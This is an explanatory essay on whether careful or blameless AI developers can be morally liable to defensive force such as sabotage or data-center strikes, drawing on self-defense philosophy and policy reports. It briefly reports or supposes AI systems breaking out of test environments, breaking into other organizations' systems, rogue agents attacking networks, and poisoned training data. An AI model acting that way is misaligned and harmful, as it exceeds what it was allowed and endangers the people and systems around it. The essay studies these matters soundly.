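# Whether non-culpable AI developers can be liable to defensive harm

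## What liability to defensive harm means, and why AI raises the question

Suppose that one country's government comes to believe that an AI program in another country may accidentally cause a catastrophe. The people who run the program think their system is safe enough, and they will not stop. The government could negotiate, wait, or try to stop them by force, which would hurt people who mean no harm. Philosophers who write about self-defense and war would ask whether those people are *liable to defensive harm*, meaning that because of something they have done, stopping them by force would not wrong them, provided that the force is necessary and proportionate. A murderer in the middle of an attack is the standard example. It is much less clear whether an engineer who endangers strangers through bad luck, honest error or carelessness can be liable too.

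### Proposals to stop AI programs by force

People who advise governments now discuss such force openly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centers. The three think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers.

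The doctrine is therefore partly a forecast, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats it as one. On this reading, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence (a system that outperforms people in every strategically important domain), so they will attack the data centers and energy supplies that the rival needs. Even a correct forecast would not settle whether the attackers would wrong the people they hit.

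*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed. AGI here means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, makes no judgment about whether or when it will arrive. He makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which is to carry out a strike. One is to hold an exercise in which officials work out when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

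Stokes wants officials to study military strikes but has stopped short of recommending one, though readers of the news could easily have thought otherwise. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) had the strikes in its headline, and so did a hostile article from the Chinese outlet 观察者网 (Guancha), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title begins with the words "utterly reckless". According to Guancha, Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" options. The kinetic ones include strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, and even preventive strikes before such a system exists. At an online event on September 3, he added that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former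 Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage about sabotage through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", along with Stokes's thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French trade-press article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

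Officials would have some earlier work to draw on. The research organization RAND runs exercises on how the United States should prepare for AGI, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an invented crisis. Each crisis threatens American national or economic security and includes signs of larger changes that AI may bring. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercises that used a scenario called "Two Moonshots".

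Guancha also reports two objections to the idea of strikes from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. He thinks strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers, and that it is extremely reckless to hit data centers over uses that may never come about. The first objection concerns the danger to millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. The second bears on what, if anything, the people inside the data center have done to lose their ordinary protection against attack.

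### Fear of domination and fear of accident

A government might want to stop a rival's AI program because it expects the program to work. The rival would then have a tool for outproducing, spying on or disarming everyone else. Or the government might expect the program to go wrong, so that the developers lose control of a system that then harms people everywhere, their own compatriots included. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count both as grounds for sabotage: a state that loses control of its AI endangers all states, and a state that keeps control of a powerful enough AI endangers its rivals. CNAS likewise lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and "new military capabilities" stands on the list right beside "large-scale misalignment or loss of control". (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

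The fear of accidents and the fear of domination have little in common as reasons for force. Good safety engineering makes an accident less likely but domination easier, because an AI that obeys its owners is a better weapon. A government therefore has reason to share its safety techniques with a rival if it fears accidents, and to hide them if it fears domination. Evidence that a rival seeks domination comes from war plans and doctrine, while evidence that an accident is likely comes from test results and security practices. A government that fears accidents also has to worry about its own companies, whereas nobody fears domination by their own side in quite the same way.

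In another RAND exercise, described in the report *Infinite Potential*, participants had to advise the US President during a "robot insurgency", a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

Few philosophers doubt that people who set out to conquer others can make themselves liable to force. This report is about the unsettled question of whether people who threaten others only by accident can be liable too.

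### What liability is, and what it is not

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks what a person who does not deserve to die must have done for killing him not to wrong him. Many later writers have kept this framing. McMahan focuses on killing for simplicity, but says that much of what he writes also applies to lesser harms. This matters for AI because killing is only the most extreme measure a government might take against developers.

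Liability differs from desert. If a man deserves to suffer, there is some reason to make him suffer even when nobody else gains by it, but liability gives no such reason. Suppose an attacker trips and knocks himself unconscious before he reaches his victim. The victim had a right to hit him a second earlier but now has no defensive reason to do so. In McMahan's account, a person who deserves a harm is also liable to it, but he can be liable to a harm he does not deserve. Even if well-meaning engineers do not deserve a cyberattack, let alone a bombing, they may still be liable to one.

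Liability to defensive harm is separate from punishment, because defensive harm must avert a danger, while punishment responds to a wrong already done. Once the danger ends, the defensive justification ends too. A government could not justify wrecking a laboratory's servers as defense if the laboratory had already shut down its program.

McMahan borrows the word "liability" from law but uses it in a moral sense. A court may order a blameless manufacturer to pay damages because local law assigns that cost to manufacturers, and a legislature may shield an industry that behaves disgracefully. A developer could obey every regulation and still be morally liable to interference, while breaking a licensing rule without endangering anyone would not make a developer morally liable to a strike.

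Harming people who are not liable can also be justified. McMahan begins from the possibility that it might be right to kill an innocent person who threatens no one if nothing else would avert some disaster. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil justification*. The person harmed is still wronged and has a complaint, and the people who did the harm may owe compensation. The harm averted must also be far greater than the harm done, which is not required when the people harmed are liable. Most people think a woman may kill two men who are trying to murder her, although that means two deaths to prevent one. Hardly anyone thinks she may kill two bystanders to save herself, and many would object to killing one bystander to save two people.

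Whether AI developers are liable affects how strong a justification a government needs to harm them in order to prevent a catastrophe. This may matter little when the government has good evidence of a catastrophe, because the harm prevented would be so large. But the chance of catastrophe will often be small or disputed, and then it matters a great deal how strong the justification must be. Liability also matters when the government can choose whom to harm. If the people directing a program are liable and the people living beside its power plant are not, a defender should accept a good deal of extra trouble to make the harm fall on the directors.

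Liability requires an *unjust threat*, a threat of harm to people who are not liable to that harm and have not consented to it. A boxer poses no unjust threat to his opponent in the ring because the opponent has agreed to the fight. The public has not agreed to the risk of an AI accident in any similar way.

### Necessity and proportionality

Even a liable person is protected from unnecessary force. Force is *necessary* only if no less harmful means would avert the threat about as well. If a cyberattack would halt a dangerous training run as reliably as a bomb, the bomb is unnecessary, and if an inspection agreement would work as well, the cyberattack is unnecessary too. Strategies that don't use force also count as alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to discourage AI-fueled conflict through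 resilience, so that a country could withstand the transition to AGI without attacking anyone. To the extent that resilience also protects people against accidents, it weakens the argument for sabotage, though it may protect them poorly if the accident is bad enough.

*Proportionality* compares the harm a defender does with the harm the defender prevents. *Narrow proportionality* limits harm to people who are liable. You may not shoot a man to stop him from stamping on your foot, even if he is in the wrong and there is no other way to stop him. *Wide proportionality* limits harm to people who are not liable. Suppose a strike on a data center would kill five senior engineers, who are liable, and twenty people in the apartment block next door, who are not. The strike is narrowly proportionate if the danger from the engineers' program is grave enough to justify killing them. To be widely proportionate,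 it must prevent a danger grave enough to justify killing the neighbors, which takes much more because they have done nothing. The strike could meet the first condition and fail the second. Hartung's worry about nuclear war concerns wide proportionality, and it could be decisive against a strike even if everyone in the building were liable.

### Judging by the facts and judging by the evidence

In one of McMahan's cases, a villain who means to kill you aims a gun at you and starts to pull the trigger. The gun is empty, but you both reasonably believe it is loaded. Would you be justified in killing him before he fires?

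Killing him would be wrong in the *fact-relative* sense, which judges an act by how things really are, because he cannot hurt you. You would have an excellent excuse, though. It would not be wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense, which judges an act by what you have good reason to believe, because your evidence suggests that you are defending your life. McMahan calls these standards objective and subjective, and he leans toward the objective one. He finds it odd that a mistake could make an act justified, when mistakes ordinarily only excuse. He also thinks that the villain may well be liable, since he is culpably trying to kill you, but that shooting him would still be unjustified because it would achieve nothing. So liability does not by itself justify harming someone.

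Evidence about the danger of an AI program can be misleading in either direction. A government might have strong reasons to think a foreign program is about to escape control, but be mistaken and kill people in a strike that prevents nothing. Developers might have extensive test results suggesting their system is safe when it is a week from causing a disaster. Those developers do nothing wrong in the evidence-relative sense, but they are doing something terrible in the fact-relative sense. Much of the disagreement over liability is about which sense should determine whether they are liable.

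### From intent to accident

People who pose unjust threats can be at fault to different degrees, or not at all. The most serious level of fault is *intent*, as when a developer releases a system in order to hurt people. *Recklessness* is the next level, and means knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's safety. A manager is reckless if she reads her team's warning that a model may break out of its test environment and starts the test anyway to meet a deadline. *Negligence* is less serious, and means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against. The manager is negligent if she never asked whether the test machines were connected to the internet. An accident is blameless if the developer makes every check that anyone could reasonably ask for and the checks miss a flaw that nobody could have found.

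A person is *culpable* when they are to blame for what they do. Someone who does wrong intentionally or recklessly is clearly culpable. Philosophers disagree about negligence, because a negligent person by definition did not have the danger in mind, and some doubt that we can blame people for failing to think of it. It is therefore also disputed whether negligent developers count as "non-culpable".

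There are several kinds of blameless people who pose threats. An *innocent threat* is a responsible agent whose voluntary act poses an unjust threat for which they are not to blame. A *minimally responsible threatener* takes a small, reasonable risk of harming others and is unlucky; the usual example is a careful motorist. A *nonresponsible threat* endangers somebody without being morally responsible for it at all, like a man pushed off a cliff onto a sunbather. AI developers act voluntarily, so they seem more like the motorist than the falling man, though that depends on how much of the danger they could have foreseen.

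### Three accounts, and how philosophers test them

Three accounts of what makes a person liable dominate the debate. The *culpability account* holds that only people who are to blame can be liable to defensive harm. The *responsibility account* holds that a person who is morally responsible for an unjust threat is liable even if blameless, provided the act that led to the threat lacked objective (fact-relative) justification. McMahan defends this account with the case of a careful driver whose car fails. The *rights-based account*, whose most influential defender is Judith Jarvis Thomson, holds that a person is liable if they will otherwise violate someone's right, whether or not they are responsible for it.

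All three make the murderer liable, so his case can't help us choose between them. They differ over people who are not to blame, which is why philosophers spend so much time on cases that look contrived. Real disasters differ in many ways at once, such as who knew what, who profited and how many died, whereas an invented case can change one of these and hold the rest fixed.

McMahan imagines that you have secretly emptied a villain's gun. The villain corners you in an alley and keeps pulling the trigger while a second villain takes aim at you from behind a narrow basement window. You can save yourself only by shooting the first villain, so that he slumps in front of the window and blocks the shot. You know that he is harmless, so if killing him does not wrong him, the reason must be that he is culpably trying to kill you, not that he threatens you. McMahan thinks that you would be justified,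 though he admits that not everyone shares the intuition. His confidence drops slightly when he changes the case so that the gunman at the window aims at another innocent person. After several more changes, he concedes that he does not know where to draw a principled line.

The concession reflects both the strengths and the limits of the method. Cases like this can show that an account has a consequence its defenders had not noticed, and they can isolate the feature a judgment depends on. They are less useful when thoughtful people simply react differently. They also rest on stipulations that no intelligence service will ever know to be true of an AI program, such as that it will certainly kill and that only one act can stop it. A verdict about the alley therefore does not carry over to a data center until that uncertainty is taken into account.

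### The forms that coercion can take

"Defensive harm" covers a wide range of measures, and arguments about AI quickly go wrong when one person means sanctions and another means missile strikes. The mildest measures are economic sanctions on a company or country and travel bans on its staff. A government can also seize chips or bank accounts, and arrest developers who come within its reach. Sabotage may mean a cyberattack that corrupts a training run, or an infiltrator who damages the cooling system. It need not injure anyone, but it could harm patients at a hospital that rents computing from the same data center. Strikes on data centers will probably kill some of the people who work there, and strikes on the power supply will affect people who have never heard of the program. The most severe measures are the deliberate killing of particular scientists, and war.

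A person can be liable to some of these harms and not others. A negligent developer might be liable to the loss of her servers, and perhaps to arrest, but not to death, and a junior technician on the same project might be liable only to the loss of his job. Timing matters as well as severity. Force is *pre-emptive* when it responds to an imminent attack, and *preventive* when it responds to a danger that is neither present nor imminent. Most of the measures that Stokes asks officials to consider would be preventive, because they are meant to stop China before it has AGI.

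## The developer who could not have known: the falling man and the rigged phone

Among developers, those who could not have known that they were dangerous have the strongest claim to be spared defensive harm. Philosophers have argued about such people since the 1970s, mostly using the example of a man who falls off a cliff.

In Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), you are lying in the sun on your deck below a cliff-top park when a villain pushes a heavy picnicker over the edge. If he lands on you, you will die and he will survive, because your body will break his fall. You only have time to shift your awning, which will send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks you may shift it. McMahan replaces the awning with a sun umbrella on which you can impale the man, because some philosophers would say that deflecting him merely lets him die.

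In McMahan's own case, a villain has tied you to a bomb and secretly altered a stranger's cell phone so that the "send" button will set the bomb off. The stranger has entered a number and is about to press the button. You can't escape or warn him, but you could kill him with a weapon the villain has left you. Unlike the falling man, the stranger is acting by free choice, which makes him more like a developer.

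### Thomson's argument from rights

Thomson discusses two truck drivers before she turns to the falling man. The first hates you and is trying to run you down in a meadow, and you have an antitank gun. You may obviously blow up the truck. The second does the same thing, but only because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may blow up his truck too, so the first driver's fault can't be what makes it permissible to kill him. She thinks you may also kill the falling man, although he isn't attacking you at all.

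Thomson argues that all three men lack a right that you not kill them, because they will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Her controversial claim is that someone can violate a right without being at fault. Thomson points out that the drugged driver has a perfect excuse for running you over but surely has no right to do it. If he has no right to do it, you have a right that he not do it, and he will violate that right if he kills you. She thinks that violating a right doesn't require agency either, so the falling man would also violate your right by killing you. Her article predates the rigged phone, but the same reasoning would cover the caller, who has no right to blow you up.

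Thomson accepts that the falling man may not fight back and that any passer-by may kill him to save you. A bystander is not about to kill you, so he keeps his right not to be killed, and you may not turn a runaway trolley onto him to save yourself. This view would help a government justify attacking a foreign AI program. The government would have to show that the program was about to kill people, but it could ignore what the developers knew.

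### Whether a falling body can violate a right

McMahan objects that a boulder or a charging tiger can kill you but can't violate your rights, because rights are constraints on what agents do. The falling man has no more control over his path than a boulder has. McMahan (2018) similarly argues in *Nonresponsible Killers* that nobody can have a duty not to fall on you if they cannot help falling, because "ought" implies "can".

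Thomson's defenders can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains, that only moral agents violate rights, which excludes boulders, and that people sometimes fail in duties they can't control. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have failed in a duty even though you didn't choose to forget. The example is not a close match, because you could have written the lunch down, whereas the picnicker had no reason to take precautions against being pushed.

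The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that someone who maliciously blocks your way out of a fire seems liable to defensive harm. If neither fault nor agency matters to liability, as Thomson holds, someone who blocks your way innocently must be liable too. But Thomson also says that you may not knock an innocent man off a narrow bridge to escape a gunman.

### Otsuka's comparison with bystanders

If the falling man keeps his right to life, killing him seems like killing a bystander. In *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, Otsuka (1994) argued that the two are morally equivalent. He defined a bystander as someone who neither endangers your life nor is responsible for whatever does. The falling man does endanger you, but he is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is. According to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), Otsuka starts with the bystander,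 moves on to the falling man and then to attackers under mind control, and finds no morally relevant difference between these cases. In *Refuting Otsukas MET*, Smith (2023) objects that people who are happy to kill in the last of Otsuka's cases can easily accept killing in the earlier ones.

That reply is harder to give to the example Otsuka used when he restated the argument in 2016. A train is coming, and you can survive only by getting into a tiny alcove that somebody already occupies. You would have to crush him or throw him in front of the train. Thomson had discussed nearly the same case and thought you may not do either.

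Frowe thinks Otsuka's comparison fails because killing a bystander means using him, while killing the falling man only removes a danger. A starving man who eats somebody needs that person to be there, but you would be better off if the falling man weren't there. McMahan replies with a case in which a murderer's intended victim has a weak gun and an innocent person is blocking his line of fire. He must shoot her to get a clear shot at the murderer. He would be better off if she weren't there, so he isn't using her, yet killing her seems wrong.

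Frowe agrees that it is wrong. But she says the woman only obstructs the victim's defense, whereas the falling man will kill his victim directly. In her view, people have a stronger duty to accept harm to themselves to avoid killing directly. If the falling man could steer away by breaking his own leg, perhaps he would have to. Since he can't steer, others may impose on him the harm he would have had to accept. Frowe concedes that he would not have to accept death. She thinks the extra harm of killing him is justified as a lesser evil, because it is so much smaller than the harm of the victim's death.

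McMahan denies that a helpless person has a duty that others could enforce. He also imagines a villain who drops one unconscious person down a well onto another while a stranger with a ray gun watches. He argues that Frowe's view would require the stranger to kill the falling person to save the one below, which seems to him impermissible.

McMahan admits that killing a threatener who isn't responsible seems permissible to him. He suspects that people confuse permission with excuse and carry over their reactions to ordinary murderers. He may be right, but an opponent could equally suspect that we carry over our reactions to ordinary bystanders when we judge the woman in the line of fire. The argument is more convincing about liability than about permission, because even people who are sure that you may kill the falling man find it hard to say what he did to lose his rights.

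This dispute is about killing one person to save one person, and lesser harms are easier to justify. McMahan thinks someone whose body is about to kill you would have a duty to prevent it if they could, even at some loss to themselves, but they would not have to accept a greater loss than an uninvolved person would. Most of us would think a stranger must give up a computer if that is the only way to save a life. A developer who could not have known of the danger might likewise have to accept losing a training run, even though a lethal strike would wrong her.

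### The victim's special permission, and whether a state could use it

Perhaps you may kill the falling man even though he isn't liable, because you may give your own life special weight. Jonathan Quong defends such a permission, which would also let you kill the man with the phone. But both men may give their own lives special weight too, so they would be permitted to fight back. Frowe rejects this permission and instead bases her defense of killing innocent threats on the duty to bear costs.

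It is hard to say where such a permission would stop. Thomson imagines captors who starve you in a dungeon and then put a baby in front of you. You may not eat the baby, however much weight your own life has. Quong and others have proposed principles that would forbid such killings, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their verdicts still clash with common intuitions in many cases. Thomson also denies that a victim could have a permission that other people lack. Whatever I may do to save my own life, she says, I may surely do for someone I love. But if the permission covers only people I love, then whether I may rescue someone might depend on whether I love him.

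A government that sabotages a foreign laboratory would have to get its permission to do so from its citizens. Bazargan-Forward argues in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* that you can authorize somebody to do on your behalf what would otherwise be impermissible for them. If that is right, people in danger from a foreign AI system could perhaps act through their government, much as they might act through a bodyguard. But the government could not invoke this permission for people in other countries who never authorized it, so it would need some other justification for defending humanity at large. And if the developers are not liable, they could permissibly resist the sabotage, which makes this justification an unattractive basis for policy between nuclear powers.

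A worldwide catastrophe would blur these distinctions, because both the officials who ordered the sabotage and the developers would be among the potential victims. But the special permission, like liability, would matter most when the danger was too small or doubtful for a lesser-evil justification, which is also when we should be most suspicious of a state's partiality toward its own people.

### McMahan's foreseeability condition

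The rigged phone case led McMahan to change his theory. He had assumed that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is at least slightly responsible for it, however good their excuse. The man with the phone acts voluntarily, and pressing the button is unjustified in the fact-relative sense, yet he seems no more responsible than the man falling off the cliff. McMahan therefore classes him as a nonresponsible threat.

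To explain this verdict, he adds a *foreseeability condition*. A person is responsible for an unjust threat only if the act behind it was of a type known to carry a risk of significant harm to others, or if the person ought to have foreseen a non-negligible risk in the circumstances. Driving is a risky type of act even when the driver is careful, but making a phone call is not, and nothing about the circumstances should have alerted the caller. If he had noticed strange wires coming out of the phone, he might have been responsible.

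Being able to foresee a harm is not enough to make someone liable. A murderer's mother could have foreseen a tiny chance that any child she had would grow up to kill, but nobody thinks she is liable. McMahan thinks this is because having a child does not cause the child's later crimes in the right way. But he thinks an official who invents specious legal arguments for torture can be liable, even though someone else does the torturing. He does not try to say in general which causal connections count.

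Critics of the condition point out that the driver and the caller differ only in degree. Somebody could have rigged your phone, though it's extremely unlikely. Why should a small difference between two tiny probabilities decide whether killing someone would wrong him? McMahan sets aside how likely a harm must be and relies on types of activity. But any act belongs to many types. Making a phone call is safe, while making one in a city where terrorists are known to rig phones may not be.

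The harm should also be connected to what makes the activity risky. Suppose a villain wires a bomb that threatens you to a motorist's turn signal. Driving is risky, but its risks have nothing to do with bombs, and the motorist seems just as innocent as the man with the phone. McMahan's condition probably needs to be amended to exclude such cases.

### Corrupted data, a stolen model and a published method

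Suppose a small company makes a program for scheduling deliveries to hospitals. An outsider has secretly corrupted the program's training data so that, on a certain date, it will cancel every order for insulin. The company has made all the usual checks and is about to release the program. Its engineers are in much the same position as the man with the phone, and on McMahan's view they are not liable to be killed.

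Now suppose the outsider corrupts the data of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, whose model can write and run software unsupervised. This developer could not have discovered the sabotage either. But such work is risky because the model might behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and a driver can be liable without foreseeing which part of the car will fail. This company would therefore find it much harder to claim that it is like the man with the phone. The outsider's involvement may not help it, since Thomson, for one, thinks it makes no difference whether a villain or a gust of wind sends the man over the cliff.

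The developer case also differs from the phone case because a government can usually contact developers. If it knows about the corrupted data, it can tell them, and if they listen, force is unnecessary. If they see good evidence and release the program anyway, they can no longer plead ignorance. McMahan similarly says that if the falling man could steer away without suffering unreasonable harm but refuses, he becomes liable to more harm than he would have suffered by steering away.

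If criminals steal a copy of a laboratory's model and prepare to use it in an attack, they pose the threat rather than the laboratory. The laboratory could still have easily foreseen that someone would try to steal something so valuable. Philosophers disagree about whether people who supply a killer with poisoned arrows share his liability. Some say that they do only if they are working with him, and a laboratory is not working with the criminals who rob it. In any case, attacking the laboratory after the theft would be unnecessary because it would not get the model back. Before the theft, a government might have had good reason to force the laboratory to guard the model better.

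An academic who publishes a faster way to train neural networks is further removed from any harm. If a company uses her method ten years later in a dangerous system, she seems more like the murderer's mother than the man with the phone. She might have guessed that someone would misuse it one day, but other people's choices come between her paper and the danger. Authors can still be liable, as McMahan's torture official shows. A researcher who publishes instructions for removing the safeguards from a dangerous model may be liable to some harm for similar reasons. But once a paper is public, harming its author will rarely prevent any harm.

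The people who run frontier AI programs can't plausibly claim that harm from their work as a whole was unforeseeable. They may think the public warnings that developers could lose control of their systems are exaggerated, but they can't claim never to have heard them. It is more believable that harm was unforeseeable to a contractor who labels photographs without knowing what they are for, or when the harm has nothing to do with the known dangers of AI. For those who run frontier programs, it seems better to ask how much responsibility they bear for knowingly taking a risk, as every motorist does.

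## The careful developer: the driver whose car fails

McMahan imagines a man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. One day a freak fault sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. It will kill her unless she blows it up with an explosive she happens to have, which would also kill the driver. The driver has been neither reckless nor negligent, yet McMahan thinks he is liable to be killed.

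The driver is not liable on the culpability account, because he has done nothing blameworthy. If McMahan is right that the driver is liable anyway, AI developers can't escape liability just by being careful.

### The argument for liability

McMahan's reasoning has roughly six steps:

1. The driver chose to drive, and nothing forced him to.
2. He knew that even careful driving carries a tiny risk of killing somebody.
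3. The risk has now come about. He threatens a pedestrian who has neither consented to the danger nor made herself liable to it, and a trip that will kill her lacks fact-relative justification, however reasonable it seemed when he set out.
4. Either he or the pedestrian must die, and they can't share the harm.
5. When two people can't share a harm, it is fairer for it to fall on the one who is responsible for the danger than on the one who isn't.
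6. The driver is therefore liable to be killed, if the pedestrian has no less harmful way to save herself.

The argument rests on the driver's choice to drive a car for his own purposes, knowing that it might hurt someone. The pedestrian made no such choice, though she too could have prevented the accident by staying at home. McMahan admits that this difference is of "comparatively slight moral significance", but he thinks it settles the matter because nothing else can.

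McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, makes the point more generally. If one of two people must suffer some great harm, and the only relevant difference between them is that one is very slightly responsible for their predicament, that slight responsibility decides who should suffer it. For example, if two people have otherwise equal claims to the last place in a lifeboat, the fact that one of them accidentally knocked a hole in the ship might decide who gets it, though it would be absurd to throw that person out of a half-empty boat for the same reason.

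The driver's liability is therefore easily defeated. If the pedestrian could save her life by only injuring him, while suffering a minor injury herself, she might have to do that, and killing him instead might wrong him. Some other important difference between him and the pedestrian could also outweigh his responsibility. Philosophers who agree that he is liable to some harm may disagree about how much. Saba Bazargan, for instance, thinks he is liable to serious harm but not to death.

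McMahan says that most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about this case, so we need a theory to decide what to think. His argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step, the appeal to fairness. If that appeal fails, we have no firm intuition about careful drivers that could support his conclusion instead.

### Strict liability and ultrahazardous activities

McMahan compares his account with tort law, under which people sue each other for injuries. Usually a defendant has to pay only if they were at fault. For some activities, courts apply *strict liability*, and the defendant has to pay however careful they were. The culpability account resembles the ordinary rule, and the responsibility account resembles strict liability. The main difference is that a court decides who should bear a harm after it has happened, while a defender decides beforehand.

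McMahan holds that everyone who drives has fair notice that they must bear the consequences if something goes wrong. He finds it significant that no rule of tort law corresponds to Thomson's rights-based account. If the man pushed off the cliff landed on you and only broke your leg, no form of strict liability would require him to compensate you.

A careful driver who injures a pedestrian wouldn't have to pay either, which complicates the comparison. McMahan concedes this, and thinks the law would be more just if the driver did have to pay, although lawmakers also have to consider side effects. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, suggests that the law spares careful drivers because driving benefits nearly everyone, including people who don't drive. He contrasts driving with setting off legal fireworks in your backyard. If a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye,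 you may well have to pay even though you took every reasonable precaution. The same goes for people who keep venomous snakes and companies that transport volatile materials.

Some lawyers would now add AI companies to that group. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. American courts call an activity *ultrahazardous* if a serious risk of harm remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, as with dynamite blasting or handling nuclear waste. Porcaro thinks advanced language models fit this description because their makers report that the models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, and nobody expects the safeguards to be perfect.

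Under Porcaro's proposal, the victim of an AI break-in might be able to recover the whole loss from either the company that hosts the model or the customer who uses it. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to work out what a careful developer would have done. He doesn't expect an easy win in court, because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and damage to property, and a data breach often involves neither. But American states set their own tort law, so a state legislature could adopt the rule without waiting for Congress.

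Porcaro also says that his proposal does nothing to ease worries about existential risk. A company can pay for a stolen database, but it can't compensate people who are dead, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt it long before it had paid the survivors. For harms of that size, people would have to rely on prevention, which might involve force.

### Why a duty to pay does not make someone liable to force

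Even if a careful developer would have to pay for an accident, it doesn't follow that the likely victims may use force to prevent it. One of Bazargan's examples shows why. A hiker who is badly hurt through no fault of his own breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. He is right to do so, and he owes the owner for the broken window and the medical supplies. But the owner, had he been there, could not permissibly have kept the hiker out, so the hiker has a duty to pay without being liable to force.

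Bazargan instead uses the story to answer philosophers who think it unfair to hold the driver liable when he has done all that morality could ask of him. The hiker has done so too, yet he owes money, so good conduct can't rule out every kind of liability. Bazargan then explains why the driver is more open to defensive force than the hiker. Breaking into the cabin is right even when we know all the facts, but driving a car that is about to kill someone is not. This explanation seems good, but it doesn't rely on the duty to pay. The driver is open to force because he is responsible for a threat without fact-relative justification, as McMahan had already said.

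Tadros argues in *Duty and Liability* that people are liable to a harm if they have an enforceable duty to bear it for a particular purpose, whether or not they are responsible for anything. From 2010, people in Britain who earned more than £150,000 had to pay half of the excess in tax. Even if that was just, it didn't follow that anyone could take the same money for any other good cause, and the taxpayers may not have been morally liable to pay it towards an unjust war. The amount of harm matters too. Tadros supposes that you must lose a finger, if necessary, to save a child from drowning in a pond, but that you need not lose a foot. Similarly, a company may have a duty to compensate hospitals for a computer failure, but it would take a separate argument to show that its engineers must also bear arrest or a missile strike.

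Strict liability and defensive harm also differ in practice. A court can hear both sides before it orders anyone to pay, and companies can spread the cost through insurance. Bazargan, following the philosopher David Rodin, points out that defenders are usually interested parties who act in haste and without all the facts, which is a reason to seek redress afterwards where possible. (Redress isn't possible for the loss of a life, which is why we allow people to defend themselves at all.) Some of the reasons for strict liability also have no bearing on whether a person has lost any protection against harm. Porcaro wants it partly because large penalties would encourage companies to build better safeguards and stop them from passing their costs on to the public. Those are good reasons to make a company pay, but they don't show that killing an engineer wouldn't wrong her.

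Frowe thinks the two kinds of liability are more closely connected than this. Suppose your brakes fail and your car is about to flatten my fence. You would owe me for the fence, and it seems I may stop the car by denting it instead of waiting to sue you. She explains both by the principle that you may take certain risks for your own benefit only if you are willing to bear the costs yourself. If she is right, a duty to pay is at least evidence of liability to force. But the principle is close to the fifth step of McMahan's argument, so it can't help anyone who doubts that step.

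### Lazar's objection: responsibility or only risk?

In 2009 the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that the appeal to responsibility reduces to an appeal to risk-taking, which is too weak a basis for liability. The driver chose to drive carefully, not to threaten the pedestrian, and millions of other people made the same choice that day and got home safely. If he lost his right not to be killed by making that choice, it is hard to see why they didn't lose theirs. Otherwise, he must have lost it because his car failed, which was bad luck.

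Lazar was thinking partly of soldiers. He concluded that soldiers who hope to fight without violating anyone's rights need a different theory of self-defense. If there isn't a better one, he argued, they must either accept pacifism or find reasons strong enough to override the rights of the people they kill. A government that accepted Lazar's argument would likewise have to justify attacking careful AI developers as a lesser evil.

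McMahan had already partly answered this. He imagines that the runaway car is heading for a second driver instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers have taken the same risk with other people's lives, but he expects most people to agree that the second may defend himself and that the first may not fight back. So liability requires causing an unjust threat as well as taking a risk, and the millions of drivers who got home safely haven't caused one.

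McMahan replies to the complaint about luck that most people already accept that luck can affect liability. His later paper suggests a better reply, that the bad luck has already happened and someone will die because of it. The pedestrian's luck is as bad as the driver's, and she did nothing to bring it about. Lazar may be right that taking a tiny risk is a trivial reason to lose one's life. But on this reply, the driver's risk-taking only has to carry more weight than anything the pedestrian has done.

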